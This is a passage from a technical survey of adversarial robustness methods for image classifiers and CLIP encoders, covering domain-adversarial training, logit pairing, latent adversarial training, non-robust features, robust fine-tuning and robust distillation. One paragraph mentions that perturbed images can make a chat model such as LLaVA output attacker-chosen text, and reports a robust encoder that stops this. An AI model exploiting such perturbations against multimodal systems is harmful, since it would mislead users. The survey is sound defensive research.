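Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images therefore lowers the predicted rate only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger.

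The choice of training data seemed to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as much data and did slightly worse.

Zimmerli's group also fine-tuned three copies of an ordinary ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks generalised to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns with new colours. Six people who labelled images with the same kind of pattern were right more than 93% of the time, even when the pattern was most opaque.

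## Adversarial representation learning, from 2018

The methods so far use a network's final answer to measure its error. A classifier first turns the image into a list of internal activations, called its representation or features. In most networks, the last layer only takes weighted sums of these features to score the classes. If small changes to an image barely moved the features, they would rarely change the answer, and any other model built on the same features would benefit too.

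The name "adversarial representation learning" covers two ideas. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to tell from the features which collection an image came from, while the main network learns features that hide the image's source. This involves no attack on the images. The other idea is adversarial training aimed at the features themselves, where an attack perturbs the image or the activations and the network learns to keep its features stable and useful. Adversarial Feature Desensitization (2021) combines the two.

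### Features that hide an image's origin

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) addresses a problem that can arise when a developer has plenty of labelled images of one kind, such as computer-drawn road signs, but only unlabelled images of the kind that matters, such as photographs of real signs. A network trained on the drawings often does badly on the photographs.

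Their network has three parts: a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$, and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$ that guesses whether the features came from a drawing or a photograph. Training looks for a balance point of

$$E = L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

The extractor and label predictor lower $E$, while the domain classifier raises it by predicting the domain more accurately. Only the labelled images contribute to $L_{\text{label}}$, but all images, labelled and unlabelled, contribute to $L_{\text{domain}}$.

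A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this easy to program. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the way back. Suppose that for one weight in the extractor, the label loss has a gradient of 0.5 and the domain loss has a gradient of 0.2. Ordinary training on both losses would use the sum, 0.7. With the reversal and $\lambda = 1$, training uses the difference, 0.3. This smaller step still lowers the label loss, but by less, in order to help the domain classifier less.

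The justification is an older theorem, which shows that, apart from terms that shrink with more data, the error on the new images is at most the error on the labelled ones, plus a distance between the two sets of features, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both. One can estimate the distance as $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate of a domain classifier. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6, and random guessing, which is wrong 50% of the time, gives 0.

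| Labelled images | New images | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained with the new images' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST digits over photographs | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Synthetic numbers | SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Synthetic road signs | Real road signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

The method failed when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy was about 25% with or without it. The theorem allows for such failures, because making two sets of features look alike overall doesn't guarantee that the threes in one set end up next to the threes in the other.

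### Clean and attacked images as two domains

In *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2021), Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues applied this theory to attacks by treating unaltered images as one domain and adversarial examples as the other. Unlike in Ganin's setting, the developer knows the correct labels for both domains, and the adversarial domain keeps changing because the attack depends on the model's current weights.

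Write $z$ for the features of an unaltered image and $z'$ for those of its attacked version. A discriminator $D$ gives a positive score to features that look unaltered and a negative one to features that look attacked. With $S(a) = \log(1+e^a)$, the two competing losses are

$$L_D = S(-D(z)) + S(D(z')), \qquad\qquad L_F = S(-D(z')).$$

Each training step attacks a batch of images and then makes three updates:

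1. Update the feature extractor and the classifier to lower the ordinary loss on the unaltered images.
2. Update the discriminator to lower $L_D$, so that it separates the two sets of features better.
3. Update the extractor to lower $L_F$, so that attacked images produce features the discriminator accepts as unaltered.

If the discriminator gives an attacked image a score of $-2$, $L_F$ is about 2.13, and it falls to about 0.31 once the extractor has changed enough to raise that score to 1. The discriminator also receives the correct class, so the extractor has to give a perturbed image of a pig features like those of other pigs, rather than features typical of an unaltered airliner.

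Bashivan's group argue that this should generalise to new attacks better than ordinary adversarial training. An attack finds only an approximate worst case, so ordinary adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial error, whereas their theorem gives an upper bound. But that upper bound depends on the distance between unaltered images and the adversarial examples that the training attack finds, and a trained discriminator only estimates this distance. The bound therefore gives little information about perturbations that the training attack misses.

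Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this matters. All three networks are ResNet-18s trained with a budget of 0.031. The results for the feature method come from the better of its two versions, which borrows its losses from the Wasserstein GAN.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
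| Adversarial Feature Desensitization | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

Under PGD, the feature method led by six points, but under AutoAttack it fell 22 points and finished six behind TRADES. One would expect a drop that large if the method partly hides its gradients. The PGD baseline was also weak, scoring more than ten points below the one Wang's group later trained with the same network design. The feature method also trailed both baselines under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, though it was slightly ahead on MNIST. Training took 31% longer than PGD training and 4% longer than TRADES.

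The group also tried replacing the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between the features of an image and those of its attacked version. On MNIST this gave a robust accuracy of only about 80%, and it generalised poorly to other attacks. A similar penalty had already caused problems in 2018.

### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, observed that adversarial training tells a network that a photograph of a pig and its attacked copy are both pigs, but not that the copy is more like this photograph than like any other pig. They added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits, the raw class scores $f(x)$:

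$$J + \lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of $x_i$, $m$ is the number of pairs and $J$ is the usual loss on a half-clean, half-adversarial batch.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels and an attacker aiming at specific wrong classes, reported accuracy rose from 3.9% with PGD training to 27.9% with pairing. Adversarial examples made on the network trained with pairing lowered the accuracy of Tramèr's ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

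Two of the Kannan group's results should have raised suspicion, because the methods also seemed to make networks highly robust without training on any adversarial examples. As a control, the group paired random unaltered images, usually of different classes, and saw this effect on MNIST and SVHN. Penalising large logits, which they called logit squeezing, did even better on MNIST.

Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan's group had published. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy considerably, and attacks of up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. The model predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Kannan's group accepted the result but replied that their figures came from different models, which they had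 not released.

Engstrom and colleagues traced the weakness to departures from Mądry's min-max objective. The training loss included unaltered images, so the network no longer learned only from the worst case. The training attack also targeted particular wrong classes, so it searched for the image most like, say, an airliner instead of the one with the highest loss. Plots showed that the loss surface was sometimes lower and bumpier close to a test image, so gradient attacks needed more steps but still succeeded.

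In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) thought this test too narrow, because it covered a single model trained on clean examples, whereas Kannan's group mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. They trained many versions and attacked each with more and larger steps and many random starts. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD with the usual settings but only 5.0% against the best of 10,000 starts. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16 levels on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

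| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial examples | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial examples, with pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial examples | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial examples, with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped by two to four points when half the batch was unaltered, but little or not at all when the network trained only on adversarial examples. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Mosbach's group could not rule out that even the remaining gain came from a distorted loss surface.

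TRADES uses a similar penalty and has held up much better, so logit pairing's failure doesn't rule out every penalty of this kind. The TRADES attack searches for the perturbation that raises the penalty most, while logit pairing computed its penalty at a point chosen for another purpose.

### Attacks that start inside the network

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) directly perturbed the hidden activations of networks that adversarial training had made robust to changes in the image. Very small perturbations were enough to fool the networks.

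Split the network at some layer, so that $h(x)$ gives the activations there and $g$ turns them into an answer. The perturbation $\eta$ now goes in at the split:

$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\eta),\, y\big).$$

Ordinary adversarial training trains $g$ to handle only the activations that its image attack produces, so $g$ may fail if a stronger image attack produces slightly different ones. Kumari's group built a new image attack that exploits the weak inner layers. They also fine-tuned robust networks to withstand perturbations at those layers as well as in the image, which they called latent adversarial training (LAT). Szegedy's group had perturbed hidden layers in 2013, but their aim was to improve ordinary accuracy. Researchers later adapted LAT to language models.

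A perturbed activation doesn't have to correspond to any possible image. Training against it can therefore cover attacks that a search over pixels would miss, but the network may also use capacity to resist attacks that no one could carry out.

### Robust and non-robust features

All these methods assume that attacks work by changing features that should stay the same. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these features are real patterns in the data that help classify ordinary images.

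They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = \pm1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

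In Tsipras's constructed task, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 lowers it only to 0.84. Each weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03, which the same attacker lowers to $-0.03$, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

To test whether real photographs contain both kinds, the group built a version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features. They took the activations just before the last layer of an adversarially trained network, written $g(x)$, as a stand-in for the robust features. For each training image $x$ they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

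$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The group gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so any feature that the robust network ignored should no longer predict it. The group then trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The budgets are measured in the $L_2$ norm.

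| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

With only the data changed, ordinary training produced a partly robust network, and the control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. The robustness seems real, since up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss lowered it by no more than two points. The network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

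In the second experiment, the group took each training image, chose another class, and used PGD on an ordinary network to perturb the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" went into the new training set as a cat. The whole set looks mislabelled to a person.

A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%. Nothing else in the training set connected cats with their label, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

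The perturbations might have added faint visible cat features to the images, so the group made a harder version of the experiment in which the original class determined the new one, and every dog became a "frog". A network that relied on visible features would classify every real dog as a frog and score close to zero. Networks trained on this data reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version.

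On this account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

It also gives a reason for the costs of adversarial training. If training removes useful patterns, clean accuracy should fall, and the network should need more images to make up for the lost information. The group worked this out exactly for two bell-shaped classes with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. An ordinary classifier weights its inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With a small $L_2$ budget, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces $\Sigma$ with

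$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the budget grows. Suppose one input has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The second is the better predictor, but a small push reverses it. Ordinary training gives it 20 times the weight of the first. With $\lambda = 10$, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the ratio falls to 1.7. Adversarial training here acts as a prior against relying on inputs that are precise but easy to move.

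### Other accounts of the same experiments

Ilyas's group didn't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that carry no useful pattern, and a network trained on them learns nothing about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features respond to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, although the term suggests patterns that mean nothing to a person. These small parts predict the class well and are easy to alter.

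Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the network instead of the data. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Twenty activations have room for only twenty perpendicular directions, so a network that stores 100 features in them must let the directions overlap. This normally does little harm because few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore faint signals. But if one feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, an attacker who raises each of the others by 0.1 raises that feature by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. Goodfellow's group had described the same accumulation of small effects for pixels.

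They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when those features are rarer in the training data. Across 30 networks, more superposition mostly went with more vulnerability, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about half as large afterward in the networks they compared.

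Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in real networks. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a few active features at a time, and used its error as a proxy for how tightly the features are packed. Among ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, more robust networks had lower error. PGD attacks increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM attacks barely changed it.

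The evidence from small networks is good because the experimenters controlled the superposition, but the ResNet-18 results are consistent with both theories. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas's group believe, the network has fewer features to pack, which should also lower the autoencoder's error. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't vary superposition in a real network, and that superposition may be one of several causes.

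They also interpret the relabelled dogs differently. In their view, the perturbation activates overlapping combinations of useful circuits, and a new network trained on such images learns those circuits. This explanation requires separately trained networks to pack their features in similar ways. The theories also have different implications for network size. If the fragile patterns are in the data, a robust network has to give them up whatever its size, but if crowding is the cause, a larger network might keep more of its accuracy.

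### Contrastive learning without labels

If robustness depends on the features, a developer might be able to train them before having any labels. Contrastive learning already does this for ordinary features. It makes two random distortions of each image, such as crops or changes of colour, and trains the network to give them similar features and to keep them apart from those of other images. For a view with features $z$, a second view of the same image $z^+$, and other images $z^-_k$, the loss is

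$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-_k)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to it.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced robust contrastive learning (RoCL), in which the attack perturbs one view to raise this loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, so that the network confuses the view with other images. Suppose there are two other images and $\tau = 0.5$. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the others, the loss is about 0.34. An attack that changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.6 raises the loss to about 1.70. Training then pulls the attacked view back towards its partner.

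RoCL and VAT both attack without labels, but only VAT needs a classifier's probabilities. Unlike VAT, RoCL also has a usable gradient from the start, because its two views of an image already differ.

To evaluate the features, the researchers freeze them and train a single linear layer on labelled images. RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was comparable to that of supervised adversarial training, although its features were learned without labels. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced ACL, which used the same kind of loss but treated the features as a starting point for further adversarial training with labels.

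### Encoders for images and text

Contrastive learning became much more important with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar feature vectors, called embeddings. It can classify a picture without training on the specific classes ("zero-shot") by checking, for example, whether the picture's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a pig" or "a photo of an airliner". Many chat models that accept images, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, so a perturbation that fools the encoder can affect all of them.

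Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples from ImageNet. Their method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the text embedding of its class name. This keeps the link between images and text, which a new classification layer would have cut. Zero-shot robust accuracy rose by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. But TeCoA needs labels, and it pulls the embeddings towards ImageNet's classes, which can damage what CLIP had learned about other classes.

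FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), avoids both problems by using the original encoder as the target. If $\phi_0$ is that encoder, held fixed, and $\phi$ the one in training, the loss for an image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

It uses neither labels nor text. The maximum includes the case $\delta = 0$, so a low loss also keeps the new embedding of an unaltered image close to the old one. If the loss is 0.04, the new embedding of every allowed version of the image is within 0.2 of CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image, and no allowed perturbation can move the new embedding by more than 0.4.

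A chat model built on CLIP can therefore switch to the new encoder without retraining. With the original encoder, an attacker could perturb an image to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. Schlarmann's group report that these attacks stopped working after they swapped in the robust encoder, and that FARE preserved CLIP's ordinary abilities better than TeCoA. The method protects only against small changes to images, not against attacks through text.

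Both methods repair an encoder after its main training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains a CLIP-style model on adversarial images from the start, using web data. It also uses adversarial images when teaching a chat model to follow instructions about pictures.

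## Adversarial transfer learning, from 2019

Schlarmann's group could put a robust image encoder into an existing chat model without retraining the rest of the model. This is transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained for one purpose, usually with plenty of data, and reuses it for another.

Researchers combine transfer learning with adversarial training for two purposes. Some want the new model to be robust with less computation than full adversarial training requires. Others only want ordinary accuracy on a new task, and use an adversarially trained network because it may be a better starting point.

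In a "transfer attack", which is distinct from transfer learning, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. The two subjects overlap, though. According to *Defense That Attacks*, examples made on adversarially trained models fool other models more often than examples made on ordinary ones, especially when the target is also adversarially trained. Publishing a robust model can therefore also help attackers.

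### Robust pre-training

Schmidt's group had argued that robust training needs more data than CIFAR-10 provides. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika took the extra data from a different task. They adversarially trained a wide network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR for five epochs. Accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

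The gain depended little on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Removing 153 related classes from ImageNet lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point. The attack used in pre-training mattered more, since pre-training with targeted attacks, or without any attack, gave little robustness.

The baseline of 45.8% makes the improvement look larger than it probably is. It came from a network that had fitted its attacked training images perfectly. Rice's group later reached 57.7% with a similar network and no pre-training by stopping training at the best epoch. Some of the gain may therefore come from the short fine-tuning, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. But when Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained only the last layer on the new task, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, so much of the robustness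 must have come from the pre-trained features.

Most downloadable pre-trained models have had no adversarial training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) studies adversarial fine-tuning of such models, including vision transformers, and proposes changing the perturbation budget on a schedule during fine-tuning.

### Keeping robustness through fine-tuning

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) wanted to avoid having to generate attacks on the new task. They first looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They divided Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on unaltered images. Robust accuracy held steady, and even rose slightly, when they retrained only the final layers, but it dropped suddenly once they reset more blocks.

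This suggested that the robustness came from the features, so a new last layer on top of frozen features might inherit it. If $z(x,\theta^*)$ are the features computed with the frozen weights $\theta^*$, training changes only the last layer's weights $w$:

$$\min_w\ L\big(z(x,\theta^*),\,y,\,w\big).$$

The table compares ordinary source networks with adversarially trained ones. The budget was 8 levels, or 5 when ImageNet was the source. Robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05% with an ordinary source network.

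| Source | New task | Clean accuracy, ordinary source | Clean accuracy, robust source | Robust accuracy, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half the CIFAR-100 classes | The other half | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

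Some robustness survives the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy is only 17.70%, compared with 45.84% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself. Freezing is most useful when data are scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, frozen ImageNet features gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than freezing.

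The group also found a case of gradient masking. When they put five hidden layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet network's features, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 6.61%, although the training had not involved any attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a loss that doesn't flatten out when the network is very confident, reduced accuracy to zero again. With robust features, the extra layers did not lower accuracy under either attack.

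Freezing the features costs clean accuracy, so a developer would normally let all the weights change. On unaltered images, this destroys the robustness, because nothing holds the old features in place and the network picks up fragile ones again. The remedy comes from work on networks that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It adds a penalty on the distance between the new features and the source network's:

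$$L\big(z(x,\theta),\,y,\,w\big) + \lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta) - z(x,\theta^*)\big\|_2.$$

For the first half of the run, only the last layer changes, so that the features don't have to adapt to a randomly initialised classifier. These are the results of moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10:

| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
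| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At $\lambda = 0.005$, the network is as robust as with frozen features and seven points more accurate on unaltered images. The penalty uses only unaltered images, so it doesn't directly require the features to stay stable under attack. It probably works because the weights start out robust and the penalty keeps them from moving far. FARE later used a similar penalty but measured the distance on attacked images.

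Shafahi and colleagues also used the method without changing the task. They retrained a robust CIFAR-100 network on unaltered CIFAR-100 images with a small penalty, which raised clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. All these robust accuracies were measured with 20-step PGD and might be lower under AutoAttack, which didn't exist yet.

### Distilling a robust teacher into a small student

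Robust networks tend to be large, which makes them hard to run on a phone. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large "teacher" network. These probabilities, called soft labels, contain more information than the correct class alone, such as which wrong answers are nearly right.

Dividing the raw scores by a temperature $t$ before the softmax makes this information easier to learn. If a teacher gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 5 they become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the ranking of the wrong answers has more influence on the loss.

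*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) first tested plain distillation on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With a PGD-trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, which had 44.46% robust accuracy, a student using MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, reached 38.21% without training on adversarial examples. But the result depended heavily on the teacher. A wide network trained with TRADES had 56.61% robust accuracy but produced a student with 21.69%, and a wide PGD-trained network with 45.75% produced one with 5.46%.

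They therefore attacked the student during distillation. Their method, ARD, minimises

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\ T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^t(x),\,y\big),$$

where $S^t$ and $T^t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $t$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD finds against the student using the true label. The student has to give the attacked image the answer that the teacher gives the unaltered one. The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. The group mostly set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term.

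With the TRADES teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 50.42% robust and 82.63% clean accuracy, compared with 46.90% and 80.50% for PGD training without a teacher. The student had about 5% as many weights as the teacher and needed 1.4% as much arithmetic per image. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36% and far above the 1.30% from plain distillation.

ARD takes as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours in these experiments. A version based on free training took about five hours and reached 37.07%, compared with 23.13% for free training alone.

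Much of the student's robustness comes from the attacks on the student itself. As a control, the group used a ResNet-18 with no robustness as the teacher, and the student still reached 44.61%. In another run, a student with the same design as its PGD-trained ResNet-18 teacher reached 51.21%, above the teacher's 44.46%. Robust overfitting may explain part of the gap, since Rice's group got about 53% from a ResNet-18 with early stopping and no teacher.

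Two methods from 2025 show how small the recent gains are. In DARD, Zou and colleagues changed both the attack and the labels. Their attack first focuses on images the student still classifies correctly, then gradually gives more weight to those it misclassifies. They describe soft labels that combine the teacher's predictions on the unaltered and attacked images, but the loss printed in the paper uses only the prediction on the unaltered image and nearly matches ARD's. The results are for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

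| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 81.33% | 46.63% | 58.59% | 20.85% |
| ARD | 84.01% | 45.78% | 59.50% | 21.54% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 47.75% | 61.13% | 23.44% |

On CIFAR-10, DARD has about the same robust accuracy as Wang's group got from TRADES with the same network design and no teacher (47.62%), but DARD's clean accuracy is nearly four points higher.

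Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, reversed the sizes and used a small network to guide a large one. The guide, a ResNet-18, learns from unaltered images while the large network trains alongside it. The large network's scores on attacked images $f_t(x+\delta)$ have to match the guide's scores on unaltered ones $f_g(x)$. An earlier method, LBGAT, already did this. AdaGAT adds a term that moves only the guide, so the guide minimises

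$$L\big(f_g(x),y\big) + \big\|f_t(x+\delta)-f_g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\overline{f_t(x+\delta)}-f_g(x)\big\|^2,$$

where the bar means that no gradient flows back into the large network. For the guide, the last two terms have the same gradient apart from the factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the pull towards the large network is simply 3.5 times as strong as before. This lowers the guide's clean accuracy and gives the large network targets that it can match under attack.

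On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.23% with LBGAT to 53.59%, or 53.87% in a version that takes the square root of the added term. TRADES reached 53.40% in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100, the best version reached 27.79%, compared with 27.16% for LBGAT and 25.94% for TRADES.

### Why a more robust teacher can make a worse student

The failures of plain distillation suggested that a teacher's robustness is a poor guide to its usefulness. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, showed that this also applies when the student trains on adversarial examples. They distilled networks from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18. The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, and its last column shows how much PGD accuracy the student lost between its best epoch and the end of training.

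| Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Fall from best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

The most robust teacher, Bartoldson's record network, produced a worse student than the least robust one. Teachers of the same size gave quite different results, which counts against the usual explanation that the student is too small to imitate a very large teacher. The bad teachers were all very confident in the correct class, even on images that PGD had perturbed to fool the student, so their soft labels were almost the same as ordinary labels. To test this, the pair mixed more and more of the true label into a good teacher's outputs, and the student's predictions under attack became steadily less stable from one training set to another.

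Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the harm to particular images. They adversarially trained 60 networks of each of several designs and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that every network of a given design misclassified, even at its most robust epoch. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,697 for a much wider network. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly.

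A case with two classes shows what happens next. Let $s$ be the student's score for the correct class, $\sigma(s)$ the probability that follows from it, and $q$ the teacher's probability for that class. The slope of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sigma(s) - q.$$

If the student can't represent the features that identify an image, its score is 0 and its probability is 0.5. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the slope is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. A teacher with $q = 0.99$ gives a slope of $-0.49$. Training then pushes the score up, which the student can achieve only by memorising noise in that image. The pair proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, an attacker can use this memorised noise to overwhelm the robust features the student did learn.

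In experiments with five distillation methods, including ARD, the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with a confident teacher and 50.59% with an uncertain one. This comparison covers only two teachers, but a teacher's uncertainty on the hard images also predicted student robustness across a wider collection of published models.

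*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) transfers robustness from one CLIP model to another. Adversarially fine-tuning the teacher on Tiny ImageNet before the transfer improved the student's accuracy on that dataset but drastically reduced it on several others, so an ordinary CLIP model was the better teacher.

### Robust networks as a starting point for ordinary tasks

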